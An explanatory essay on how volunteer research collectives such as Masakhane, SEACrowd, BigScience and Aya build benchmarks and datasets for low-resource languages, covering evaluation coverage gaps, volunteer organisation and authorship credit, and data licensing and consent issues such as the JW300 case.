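# Grassroots research collectives and who defines AI evaluation

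## Benchmarks, low-resource languages and the collectives that work on them

Grassroots research collectives are groups of researchers, engineers, linguists and language speakers who join by choice, mostly work unpaid at first, and set their own agenda. Several build datasets and tests for languages that commercial AI developers have mostly ignored. Masakhane works on African languages and SEACrowd on those of Southeast Asia. BigScience, which ran from 2021 to 2022, trained a large multilingual language model in the open. Language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from text and use them to produce or classify more text. All three collectives are relevant to AI evaluation, the measurement of what a model can do and where it fails. If a company announces that its model handles Yoruba or Khmer, outsiders have little way to check without a test in that language.

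### What a benchmark is

People usually compare AI models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A hypothetical benchmark might have 500 multiple-choice questions in Swahili. One question is "Mji mkuu wa Kenya ni upi?" (What is the capital of Kenya?), with the options Mombasa, Nairobi, Kisumu and Nakuru. The model picks one, and a script awards 1 point if the choice matches the stored answer, Nairobi, and 0 otherwise. A model that gets 310 questions right scores 310/500, or 62%. Blind guessing would score about 25%.

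*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a benchmark from the task and metric it contains. The task is the problem as the dataset specifies it, such as choosing among four answers to a Swahili question. The metric turns successes and failures into a single number, such as the percentage correct. The two become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods. Volunteers who write and publish 500 excellent questions therefore have only a dataset and a metric until such a community adopts them.

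The 62% score also doesn't show what a model gets wrong, since a model that knows no Kenyan geography and one that misreads Swahili grammar could both earn it. It is evidence only about these 500 questions and others much like them. Raji and colleagues object to researchers treating benchmarks as measures of far more general abilities. Their main language example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of tasks that became a standard measure of progress. GLUE's creators collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, filtered them for practical matters such as licensing and file formats, and kept eight or nine, all in English. A good result on GLUE therefore shows that a model can do a handful of sentence-level tasks in one language, which is useful to know but narrower than general language understanding.

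Researchers nonetheless work on whatever their field measures. Raji and colleagues recount that in the 1960s, the focus on chess led AI researchers to concentrate on deep tree search and the minimax algorithm and to neglect other problems and approaches. Sponsors have used this effect deliberately. The US standards agency NIST put more than $6.5 million into a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Companies also use the scores in their marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft called its model's above-human result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, "an important milestone toward general AI". These incentives presumably discourage work on languages that no popular benchmark covers, because researchers have no score to improve and companies have no result to announce.

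Adding languages does not necessarily fix the problem. Raji and colleagues explicitly reject repairing "general" benchmarks by expanding them, and ask for tests of concrete, well-scoped tasks in a stated context. Their argument supports a Hausa news-classification test whose makers claim to measure just that, and counts against a hundred-language suite whose makers average all the scores and call the result multilingual ability.

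### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or labelled data. Labelled data are examples to which a person has attached the right answer, such as sentences marked positive or negative. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much data a language has. In figures collected in May 2020 for *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020), Afrikaans had 17.5 million speakers and 91,002 Wikipedia articles, while Igbo had 27 million speakers and 1,487 articles. Luo, with 4.2 million speakers, had none.

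Researchers use the term "low-resource" loosely. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that used it and found limited consensus on what it covers. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, went through the ACL Anthology, an archive of research in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They found 4,789 papers that apply the label or a similar one to a total of 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion.

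There is also a dispute about whether missing data is the underlying problem. Nekoto and colleagues treat it as a symptom. They point out that colonial governments imprisoned authors for writing novels in their own languages, that fewer people from these societies reach a PhD, and that people who lack a suitable keyboard write less online. If they are right, collecting more text solves only part of the problem, and somebody also has to bring speakers of these languages into research.

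Most of the field sorts languages roughly into six classes that Joshi, Santy and colleagues at Microsoft Research India defined and named in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). They assigned about 2,500 languages to these classes by counting each language's labelled datasets in two large catalogues and its Wikipedia pages, which stood in for unlabelled text.

| Class | Example | Languages | Speakers | Resources |
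|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Left-Behinds | Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Virtually no text, labelled or unlabelled |
| 1, Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data |
| 2, Hopefuls | Zulu | 19 | 300 million | A small set of labelled datasets |
| 3, Rising Stars | Indonesian | 28 | 1.1 billion | A strong web presence, too little labelled data |
| 4, Underdogs | Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion | Unlabelled text on the scale of class 5, less labelled data |
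| 5, Winners | English | 7 | 2.5 billion | Plenty of both, after heavy state and industrial investment |

Class 0 holds 88% of the languages. Six years on, the classes still give a decent first guess at how well resourced a language is, but they describe individual languages badly. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource: text collections, models, benchmarks, grammars, dictionaries and parallel data (sentences paired with their translations). Among the 1,882 languages that appear in both schemes, when two languages are in different classes, the one in the higher class has the higher score 96.2% of the time. But the classes explain only 61% of the variation in scores. Scores within class 0 alone range from 0 to 60, and 47.3% of its languages have at least one digital resource.

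Some of the apparent scarcity comes from how data is labelled. Malay scores only 24, though Massoud and Ahmadi's source gives it roughly 250 million speakers, because researchers file most data from the Malay-Indonesian continuum under the code for Indonesian.

### How large the gap is

Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, compares four counts of African languages. The continent has 2,144 languages, and an estimated minimum of 150 have some automatic speech recognition (software that turns speech into text). AfroBench, a major benchmark, covers 64, and a regional language model serves 20. Marivate, of the University of Pretoria, co-wrote Masakhane's early papers and discloses a long involvement in the field.

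The four numbers come from separate sources, and a language in one count need not appear in the next, so subtracting 64 from 150 does not give the number of African languages that have speech recognition but no benchmark. The 64 are also the languages in just one benchmark suite. Marivate puts the number of African languages in any NLP benchmark at fewer than 80. Either way, the share of African languages covered is between 3% and 4%.

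Marivate's comparison shows similarly low coverage in other regions. SEACrowd's tests cover 36 of an estimated 1,300 indigenous languages in Southeast Asia, and IndicGenBench covers 29 of roughly 800 in South Asia. Benchmarks for the Americas together cover fewer than 25 of over 1,000 indigenous languages. These are shares of languages rather than speakers, and Marivate describes AfroBench's 64 languages as a relatively well-resourced subset, so the share of Africans who speak a tested language is probably well above 3%.

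Massoud and Ahmadi found 210 languages worldwide, 2.6% of their list, in at least one of nine multilingual benchmarks. The developers of Apertus, one of the models in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, report that it covers 1,849 languages, but this means only that its training data included some text in each. Users cannot check whether the model works in most of these languages with any of the nine benchmarks.

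Massoud and Ahmadi left out resources limited to a single language family, and such narrowly targeted benchmarks are much of what grassroots groups produce. Including them probably would not change the overall finding much, since Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 benchmarks, including regional ones such as AfroBench, and still counted only 219 languages.

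Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of those 219 languages appear in only one dataset (elsewhere they give the number as 48, which would be 22%), so results in those languages can't be checked against a second dataset. The ten best-resourced languages in the audit are tested on a median of 14 kinds of task. Low-resource languages are typically tested on one to three, often translation or sentiment, and almost no safety tests exist for them. Swahili, the language of the sample item above, is better covered than most of them, with 19 or more datasets. English remains far ahead of every other language. It was still the most frequent language in the collection behind *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), with nearly 1,000 appearances, even though the compilers had deliberately excluded English benchmarks.

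### Masakhane, SEACrowd and BigScience

Masakhane, roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, a machine learning school that met that year in Kenya. Fourie-Basson (2021), in *Volunteers develop first machine translation benchmarks for 30 African languages*, names the engineer Jade Abbott as its founder. Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, list three aims: to build a community of African NLP researchers, to make datasets and tools for African languages, and to find ways of doing distributed research that other communities could copy. The group worked first on machine translation. It had 144 participants from 17 African countries in February 2020 and, by Nekoto and colleagues' count, over 400 later that year; Masakhane reports more than 1,000 on its website. In 2018, the year before Masakhane began, African institutions accounted for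 five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five major NLP conferences. Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, found about 47 papers on African languages from 2019 and more than 207 from 2023. They hypothesize that groups like Masakhane helped drive the growth, alongside new funding and multilingual datasets.

*SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, June 2024) presented a data project for Southeast Asian languages. Many existing datasets for these languages were hard to find, poorly documented or in incompatible formats. The project set out to gather the datasets in one catalogue, write code that loads them in a standard form, and build tests from the data that humans had labelled or checked. Anyone can contribute. Most of the project's researchers and engineers live in the region, and they include members of AI Singapore and the Indonesian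 group IndoNLP. The 2024 catalogue held 498 entries covering nearly 1,000 languages, but the tests covered only 36 languages and 13 tasks, which suggests that little of the existing data can support an evaluation.

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and two officials responsible for the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. The officials were Stéphane Requena of GENCI, which built the machine, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, which runs it. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the project started in January 2021, launched publicly in May 2021 and held its last workshop on 27 May 2022. Its goal, according to its *Data Governance* page at the time, was to create a multilingual text corpus and an open-source large language model for the scientific community.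 The corpus was ROOTS, and the model, BLOOM, came out in July 2022. Evaluation was one of many parts of the project, with working groups adapting existing test suites and extending them to more languages. Over 1,200 people registered, and Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them.

The three collectives are organized differently, which affects the work they do. Masakhane is a network with no end date and no single product, so it can move from translation to other tasks as members' interests change. SEACrowd is a regional data project whose members spend much of their effort making other people's datasets usable. The label "grassroots" fits BigScience least well, because it was a time-limited workshop that a company coordinated on a public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the workshop's language model, the project started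 after GENCI had awarded the computing grant, with Hugging Face and the French NLP community as founding members. The volunteers chose many of their own research questions, but they joined after the founders had decided to build a large language model.

### Three meanings of "defining evaluation"

Defining how AI is evaluated can mean any of three things. The first is choosing the tasks, which includes deciding which questions to ask, in which language, and what counts as a right answer. The second is running the tests, which requires computing power, money and access to the models every time a new model comes out. The third is getting others to use the results, as when a developer reports the score or a buyer or regulator acts on it.

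Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score the answers and what to conclude. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access needed to run the evaluation. In practice, a group can have one without the other. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Swahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model.

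Publishing evaluation results does not ensure that anybody heeds them, and Adan and colleagues leave the legitimacy of evaluators outside their framework. A volunteer team could write every question, test every model it can download, and publish the results, and a developer could still release its next model without mentioning the scores.

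## Organising the volunteers: tasks, decisions and authorship

The volunteers who join a collective are usually unpaid, live in different countries and have very different amounts of training. Somebody has to divide the work, settle disagreements and decide whose names go on the paper, which is often the only reward a volunteer gets. Masakhane left most roles open, SEACrowd assigned points to each task, and BigScience split its volunteers into working groups and asked them to reach consensus.

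### Masakhane: no fixed roles

Nekoto and colleagues start from the people a machine translation project needs. Content creators write or record material in a language, and translators put it into another. Curators choose and check what goes into the dataset. Language technologists train the translation model, and evaluators measure how well it works. Stakeholders are everyone the result affects, most of whom speak one of the two languages.

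People who know the language fill all of these roles for English and French, but for most African languages outsiders fill them or nobody does. A curator who can't read a language won't notice that sentences have been paired with the wrong translations, and an evaluator who can't read it has to trust an automatic score. Nekoto and colleagues cite a 2019 project that built translation tests for Nepali, Sinhala, Khmer and Pashto without curators or evaluators who understood the languages.

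Masakhane recruited people who speak African languages or come from countries where they are spoken. It calls this method participatory research, as distinct from crowdsourcing, in which participants only supply data. Masakhane's participants were also supposed to help choose the problem, analyse the data and interpret the results.

The organisers first recruited at the Deep Learning Indaba, meetups and universities, and later through Twitter, workshops and press coverage. They set no entry requirements, because relatively few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to university. They also assigned no roles. Somebody might join as a stakeholder, hoping to translate teaching material into their own language, and after a tutorial and some mentoring they could train a model themselves. By then they would know which kinds of text the model lacked and could tell the content creators what to write next.

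The tutorial ran on Google Colab, which lets people run code on Google's computers from a browser. It showed newcomers how to train a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind most current language models) with JoeyNMT, an open translation toolkit. A beginner therefore needed an internet connection and a file of sentences paired with their translations, but no powerful computer. Experienced researchers from abroad mentored the newcomers and learned about the languages from them in return.

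Members talked on Slack and GitHub and met by video every week. They voted on the agendas and published the meeting notes so that people who missed a few weeks could still take part. Nekoto and colleagues argue that this let the research questions follow what speakers wanted. The choice of languages supports this claim. Thirty-two participants each contributed the translation pairs they valued most, producing 45 benchmarks, most of them from English into 32 African languages. Sixteen of the target languages were in class 0 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme and 11 were in class 1, and a researcher looking for an easy publication would be unlikely to choose languages from either class.

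Each of these benchmarks consisted of a test set, a trained model and the model's score, so later researchers had a score to improve on. Most of the text came from JW300, a collection of translations made for missionary work. A high score could mean only that a model had learned to translate religious prose.

Eleven members checked this by hand, often with help from family and friends. In ten days they corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages, a little under a third of the total. The sentences came from a COVID-19 survey and TED talks. The team then compared each machine translation with its corrected version using BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100. On the COVID-19 survey, Igbo scored 11.9, against 34.9 on the religious text, and Fon scored 15.4, against 31.1. Dendi scored 0.3, against 22.3, so its evaluator had evidently rewritten almost everything.

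Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the JW300 scores generally overstate quality, with Yoruba as the exception. The two sets of scores aren't quite comparable, though, because a corrected translation starts from the machine's wording and so should overlap with its output more than an independent translation would. That makes the falls for Igbo, Fon and Dendi more convincing, but it makes Yoruba's rise from 38.6 to 85.9 hard to interpret. The model may have been good at survey questions, or the evaluator may have been lenient, and we can't tell which because Yoruba seems to have had only one evaluator. Hausa had two, and their corrections produced only moderately similar scores (a correlation of 0.56).

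Still, the exercise revealed problems that an automatic score would not have shown. Igbo has many dialects, the training text mixed them, and the evaluator had to pick one. Evaluators also had to work out how to type Igbo's accented letters without a suitable keyboard and whether to borrow the English word for "data". They shared their solutions, which often worked for other languages too.

Some of the best results came from introducing people to each other. A translator in South Africa's parliament met a language technologist through the group, and they began extracting parliamentary records that were public in principle but hard to reach in internal tools. A Namibian member ran sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about clothing, songs and prayers. More than ten participants later published workshop papers of their own.

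The group listed ∀, the logical symbol for "for all", as first author to represent the whole community, followed by several dozen named people. This is generous, but it doesn't show an employer or a PhD committee what any one person did.

### SEACrowd: points for each task

SEACrowd offered strangers four tasks, each small enough to finish alone, and published in advance how much credit most kinds of contribution would earn.

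The simplest task was to fill in a datasheet, a standard description of an existing dataset. It records the dataset's languages, size, licence and task type, how people labelled the data, and where to find it. One entry in SEACrowd's tracking sheet describes AlloVera, a speech resource covering 14 languages, including Javanese, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The entry lists AlloVera's licence and associated paper, and a reviewer approved it "with notes".

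Once a datasheet was approved, a contributor could write a dataloader, a short program that downloads the dataset and converts it to a common format. Every sentiment analysis dataset, for example, ends up with columns for an identifier, a text and a label, whatever its makers called them. A researcher can load a Khmer or Thai dataset with one line of code. Lovenia and colleagues found that only 38.4% of the sources were originally on Hugging Face, so the dataloaders save a good deal of searching.

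The other two tasks concerned data that only the original team could use. Contributors could release a dataset of their own, or they could report a paper whose authors had never released theirs, and SEACrowd would then contact those authors.

Volunteers also checked submissions. Under SEACrowd's *Datasheet Reviewer SOP*, a datasheet's reviewer confirmed that the data was available, not already registered and correctly described, then awarded the points. Every dataloader needed two reviewers other than its author. If several people submitted the same dataset in the project's first weeks, the reviewer could split the points, for instance 3, 2 and 1 for a datasheet worth 6. For later duplicates, the reviewer instead approved the best version.

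Lovenia and colleagues publish the full price list:

| Contribution | Points |
|---|---|
| Datasheet for a public dataset | 2 plus bonus, at most 6 |
| Dataloader | 3, or up to 6 if difficult |
| Report of an unreleased dataset | 1 |
| Release of a private dataset | 4 plus bonus, or up to 10 if high-quality |
| Review of a datasheet | 1 |
| Review of a dataloader | 2, or up to 4 if difficult |
| Review of a report of unreleased data | 0.5 |
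| Contact with the owner of private data | 1, or up to 5 if it succeeds |

Speech and image datasets earned 1 bonus point. A language in class 1 or 2 of Joshi and colleagues' scheme added 1 point, and a language in class 0, or missing from the scheme, added 2. Anybody who reached 20 points became a co-author, and SEACrowd used the totals to order the co-authors.

Three invented contributors show how this works out:

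| Contributor | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who speaks no Southeast Asian language | 6 ordinary dataloaders (18) and 5 dataloader reviews (10) | 28 |
| Indonesian researcher | Release of one high-quality private dataset (10) and datasheets for 5 Indonesian text datasets (10) | 20 |
| Speaker of a class 0 language | Datasheets for the language's only 2 speech datasets (10) and ordinary dataloaders for both (6) | 16 |

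The engineer and the Indonesian researcher become co-authors, with the engineer ahead. The class 0 speaker earns 5 points per datasheet to the researcher's 2, but runs out of datasets and does not become a co-author. This would be common, because more than 700 of the languages in SEACrowd's catalogue have only one or two datasets. The speaker could still reach 20 points by reviewing two dataloaders, but that is a programmer's job and doesn't require knowing the language.

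Lovenia and colleagues write that they meant the system to reward rare and high-quality entries. The bonuses do favour such entries, but their effect is limited because the threshold is a fixed total. According to SEACrowd's contributor guide for newcomers, one or two datasets would generally be enough for co-authorship. Under the published point values, that is true only for somebody who releases two high-quality private collections. The organisers set the points for maintenance, experiments and writing case by case, so the table doesn't account for everybody's total.

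The paper lists 61 authors and thanks 23 other people by name for datasheets and dataloaders, presumably because they earned fewer than the 20 points needed for authorship. SEACrowd's website gives the number of co-authors as 86, which is close to the 84 people named in the paper. The paper marks some authors as major contributors, and they appear at both ends of the list, so the order isn't a simple ranking. Computer scientists often reserve the last places for senior people.

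### What SEACrowd found

Between November 2023 and June 2024 the volunteers filled the catalogue and wrote dataloaders for 399 of its entries. Only 23 languages have 20 or more datasets, and the least covered typically have just a word list or some unlabelled text. The project gave its largest rewards for releasing private data, and it opened three private datasets. Ten points and authorship of a paper can probably do little where a funder's contract or a company's commercial interests prevent release.

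Lovenia and colleagues ran the tests in 36 languages on GPT-4, Cohere's Command-R and more than a dozen open models, without giving the models any worked examples. On tasks that require understanding a text, such as sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions, Aya-101, an open model trained to follow instructions in 101 languages, did best, followed by the two commercial models. Most models built for English or for a single Southeast Asian country did worse.

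Aya-101 also performed the most evenly across languages. Lovenia and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, which here is 0 when quality is the same in every language. With languages weighted partly by number of speakers, Aya-101 scored 0.095, GPT-4 0.155, and an Indonesian model called Cendol-mT5 0.378.

Then they tested how natural the models' writing was, and the ranking changed. They trained a classifier to separate ordinary text from "translationese", the stiff style of translated text. It labelled only 8% of Aya-101's answers and 17% of GPT-4's as natural, against 59% for SEA-LION, a model that AI Singapore built for the region. The classifier was right on only 79% of its test sentences, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap between 8% and 59% is probably too wide to be an artefact. A collective that had run only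 the understanding tasks would have recommended Aya-101 even for writing letters in Thai.

In the speech tests, OpenAI's Whisper v3 handled national languages such as Indonesian and Thai far better than smaller local ones. The image-captioning test covered only four languages, because volunteers had found few suitable datasets. Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models, so the rankings are out of date. The dataloaders make it fairly easy to run the same tests on newer models.

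### BigScience: consensus on a deadline

Training a large language model involves many interdependent tasks, and BigScience had its supercomputer only for a fixed period. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022) reports participants from 60 countries and names Masakhane among the project's inspirations.

The organisers started with ten working groups and invited participants to propose more, which brought the number to 30. Their subjects included data, model design, engineering, evaluation, and law and ethics. Each group had a few chairs, and members could join several groups. Some groups pursued their own goals, including one on biomedical data and one on historical texts. Akiki and colleagues count this as a success, since the project was meant to let participants benefit from their own work even when it didn't contribute to the model.

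A group could go ahead with a decision, without a vote of all thousand volunteers, once it had dealt with every concern from people whom the decision directly affected or who had relevant expertise. For example, if an evaluation group wanted to change which languages it tested, its chairs would have to make sure that the data groups knew. The chairs of all the groups held a call every two weeks. Most other discussion happened in writing so that people in every time zone could take part. It took place on Hugging Face's company Slack, which the volunteers joined as guests.

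The ethical charter shows both the appeal and the limits of consensus. Volunteers drafted it over months of meetings and written comments, but few people engaged until there was a first draft. The organisers presented the final version to participants as a questionnaire, which left less room to argue over individual points but reached people who had no time for the meetings.

Akiki and colleagues, several of whom helped run the project, acknowledge that volunteers should ideally have agreed on rules for handling data before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing the text. Because of the deadline, the volunteers had to do much of this at the same time, "with more or less success". Participants rated communication within groups highly and communication between groups much lower. People who joined late struggled to find their way through all the channels. Several participants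 asked for more steering, even though the project was bottom-up.

When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often put its own resources into solving the problem. Two of its employees also worked as programme managers, one full-time. Akiki and colleagues think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without that help. BigScience is therefore weak evidence that a thousand volunteers can organise themselves, though it is better evidence that they can do a great deal if somebody pays for coordinators. Akiki and colleagues recommend that future projects plan for such staff early.

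BigScience never became a legal entity. People employed in industry could therefore join as individuals without much paperwork, but joining was harder for companies whose lawyers wanted a formal partner. Without a legal entity, the project also could not pay contributors or buy a licence for a dataset.

Most of the participants' complaints come from a closing survey that 24 people answered, about 2% of those who registered. None of them ruled out joining a follow-up project, and almost 70% said they would join. People who stopped participating after a month could have explained why volunteers leave, but they were presumably less likely to reply.

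### Aya: volunteers on a company's platform

Aya also had volunteers around the world and an open licence, and it used the language of participation. But Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, convened it, and most participants had a much narrower job. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where anyone fluent in a language could write a prompt and a good answer, improve an existing pair, or rate other people's work.

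Taking part was easy. Contributors needed no background in AI, and 46% of users came through a mobile browser. The organisers first chose the chat service Discord for logging in, then added Google accounts when they noticed that people in some countries didn't use Discord. In eight months, 2,997 people from 119 countries registered, and together they produced 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages. That is far more labelled text than Masakhane's early volunteers produced. Most of the pairs were for training models, but the project also released an evaluation suite that includes 250 original prompts in each of seven languages.

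But volunteers had less say in the design. The organisers had chosen the format and initially gave priority to the 101 languages covered by mT5, an existing Google model. Volunteers could still influence which languages were included. Wolof was not on the list, but its speakers contributed so much that it made the final dataset, while some listed languages dropped out for lack of contributions. On Nekoto and colleagues' scale, this is closer to crowdsourcing than to Masakhane, at least for the typical volunteer. Several of the lead authors give their affiliation as the Cohere For AI Community, so some participants evidently did much more than fill in forms.

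Aya also gave volunteers points, 2 for writing a new prompt-answer pair and 3 for rating an existing pair and editing both its prompt and its answer. Volunteers who wanted a high score therefore had a reason to edit other people's examples, although the organisers most wanted them to write new ones from their own cultures. Daily and weekly leaderboards, which users could filter by language, were meant to keep volunteers motivated.

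### Dropout and uneven effort

In each of these projects, a minority did most of the traceable work. Masakhane had about 400 participants in 2020, of whom 32 contributed benchmarks and 11 evaluated translations. BigScience could trace contributions from about 30% of the people who registered. These counts leave out good advice given in meetings, so they exaggerate the imbalance somewhat, but coordinators should probably still expect most people who sign up to contribute little.

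If the only volunteer who speaks a small language stops contributing, a multilingual benchmark loses that language, whereas losing 50 of 300 Indonesian speakers would only make the Indonesian data a bit smaller. Aya's users registered for 134 languages, including dialects, but the final dataset includes fewer than half that number. Several countries, among them Afghanistan and Tajikistan, had only one registered user. Asia supplied 58.8% of the contributions, and Singh and colleagues say they don't know why some networks of volunteers kept going and others did not. They suggest that people in some places had less spare time or different beliefs about sharing data.

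Coordinators can catch some of this early. SEACrowd contacted anyone who had claimed a dataloader and gone quiet for two weeks, and near the end it set aside time for dataloaders that had lost their contributors. A weekly count of active people per language would give a similar warning, but the total number of registered users, which projects often announce, gives almost none.

The same pattern holds across African NLP. Belay, Hussen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AfricaNLP*, analysed 1,902 papers from 2005 to 2025 and found 4,901 authors, of whom only 218, about 4%, had written five papers or more. (The paper gives the number of remaining authors as 1,683, apparently a misprint for 4,683, since the two groups must add up to 4,901.) The field has grown quickly, from 78 authors in 2006 to 1,103 in 2024, so some of the others are students who have only just started. Even so, the field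 would lose much of its experience if those 218 people left.

Belay and colleagues also found that most of the leading institutions are outside Africa. The universities of Pretoria and Stellenbosch lead among those on the continent. The funders that papers thank most often are the US National Science Foundation (52 papers) and Google (47). An affiliation shows where somebody is employed, and many African researchers work abroad, so these findings don't mean that outsiders do most of the work. The survey may well undercount work done at African universities, because it covers only papers with an English title and abstract and could identify affiliations for 1,367 of them.

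### English and credit

A project with contributors from dozens of countries needs a shared language, and it is nearly always English. BigScience's participants complained about this, and Akiki and colleagues reply that it "might be difficult to change". SEACrowd also wrote its forms, guides and review rules in English. The people this excludes are easy to overlook because they never sign up. An elderly storyteller may know a language better than any computer scientist in the collective and still be unable to read the instructions for labelling it. Masakhane's evaluators got around this informally by asking their relatives which translation was right. A project could deliberately have bilingual members run sessions in the local language, as the Namibian volunteer did for Damara. Those members would then take on a lot of extra work, which a points table would have to include.

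Credit is harder to fix, because volume is usually the easiest thing to count. SEACrowd's next project, *SEA-VL*, collected photographs that reflect local cultures. Its call for contributors guaranteed co-authorship at 200 points and awarded 1 to 2 points per photo, so somebody who only submitted photos would need at least 100. Photos from Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam earned 50% more points than those from Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines, so the organisers were clearly thinking about balance. But one photo of a ceremony that only a few villages hold might be more useful in a test of cultural knowledge than 100 photos of noodle soup, and a set number of points per photo can't reflect that.

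The alternatives also have drawbacks. If organisers judge each contribution on its merits, they can reward a rare skill, but volunteers then have to trust people they have never met. A shared credit like Masakhane's ∀ avoids negotiation over credit but gives the hardest workers little individual recognition. SEACrowd's system at least lets contributors see beforehand how many points each task earns and check their totals. A simple improvement could be to set the authorship threshold relative to how much material exists in a language, so that someone who documents everything available in a class 0 language becomes an author regardless of their total.

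Authorship is worth less to some volunteers than to others. Belay and colleagues point out that many African universities reward articles in indexed journals and give little weight to conference papers, although NLP researchers publish most of their important work at conferences. SEACrowd's paper appeared at EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, and being one of its 61 authors helps a doctoral student in Singapore or London with the next job application. A lecturer who did the same amount of work on a Masakhane paper might find that it doesn't count towards promotion.

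## Obtaining data: consent, licences and community ownership

Before a collective publishes a dataset, it has to find out who owns the material, ask the people whose words or voices are in it for consent, and record what they agreed to. It then chooses a licence, which sets out what others may do with the data, and decides who can refuse a request or withdraw material later. A collective can't license rights it doesn't hold, so one that skips the early steps can lose years of work.

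### Finding the owner: the JW300 case

Masakhane's first translation benchmarks relied mostly on JW300, a corpus of 109 million sentences in more than 300 languages. Agić and Vulić (2019) built it by copying the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, mainly the magazines *Watchtower* and *Awake!*, and matching up the sentences in every pair of languages. For many African languages, it was one of the few large sources of translated text.

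Their conference poster gives the licence as "CC-BY-NC-SA-ish". CC-BY-NC-SA is a licence from Creative Commons, the organisation that writes the best-known open licences. It lets people share material non-commercially if they credit the source and keep the same terms. The "ish" presumably meant that the website's owners had never granted that licence.

The Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) in Nairobi later audited the JW300 corpus and published a case study, *"AI for Good" Case 1*, which dates the audit to 2023. The website's copyright notice explicitly prohibited text and data mining, the processing of large amounts of material by computer. Masakhane's organisers asked for permission, but the owners refused. Masakhane then stopped using JW300, which halted translation projects and prevented members from sharing models they had trained on it.

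Some of its details are wrong. JW300 consists mainly of magazine articles rather than Bible translations, and its 300 languages come from all over the world, not just Africa. But *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), an audit of more than twenty families of corpora used in African NLP, also reports that JW300 broke the website's terms and that OPUS, the online library that distributed it, took it down. Readers can still see Masakhane's scores from 2020, but they can no longer get the text from OPUS to rebuild the tests.

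Masakhane might have had a defence elsewhere. EU law lets research organisations mine text for scientific research even if a website's terms forbid it, and American courts increasingly accept that training AI models can be fair use, according to the case study. Most African countries have no clear equivalent. Even in Europe, an informal network of volunteers might not count as a research organisation. Masakhane also has members in many countries, so the same download could be lawful for some volunteers but not others.

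Van Gassen found less obvious problems in other datasets. Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, has a CC BY label, which suggests that anyone may adapt it, but its terms also forbid derivative works. Van Gassen interprets this as ruling out annotating the text or even splitting it into tokens, the short units that language models process. The Congolese Radio Corpus relies on 405 web links, of which 402 are dead.

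The licence of WAXAL, an African speech corpus, is in dispute. *WaxalNet* (2026), a paper on speech recognition in 19 African languages, states that the corpus was collected with informed consent and released under CC BY. Van Gassen replies that WAXAL's Hugging Face page contradicts the licence claim. The speakers may have given informed consent even if van Gassen is right about the licence.

Unclear rights seem to be common. In *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, Kolobe and Monyebodi (2026) scored 249 African NLP projects for legal risk and rated 60 as high, 144 as medium and 45 as low. The scores depend partly on whether a project has a clear licence and has analysed its intellectual property, so a high rating can mean missing paperwork rather than a breach.

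### Asking speakers and recording consent

After JW300, Masakhane turned to collecting new material from speakers. Its current guide, the Masakhane Playbook, includes templates for consent, licensing and governance, and chapters on voice, text and translation. Masakhane's *Build African language datasets, the right way* offers the Playbook in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili, French and Portuguese, with a data collection app that works offline.

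The Masakhane African Languages Hub, which supports the Playbook, describes its standard for consent in Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*. Collectors should explain, in a language and format that participants easily understand, how they will use the data, and then use it only for the purposes participants agreed to. Communities should also receive fair compensation, access to the resulting technology and a say in how others use the data.

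A written form in English would not meet this standard for many elderly speakers. A volunteer could instead play a short explanation in the speaker's own language. It would need to include the uncomfortable facts that companies may use the recordings, software might imitate the speaker's voice, and nobody can take back copies that strangers have downloaded. The speaker could answer aloud, and the volunteer would store the answer with the date and the version of the explanation.

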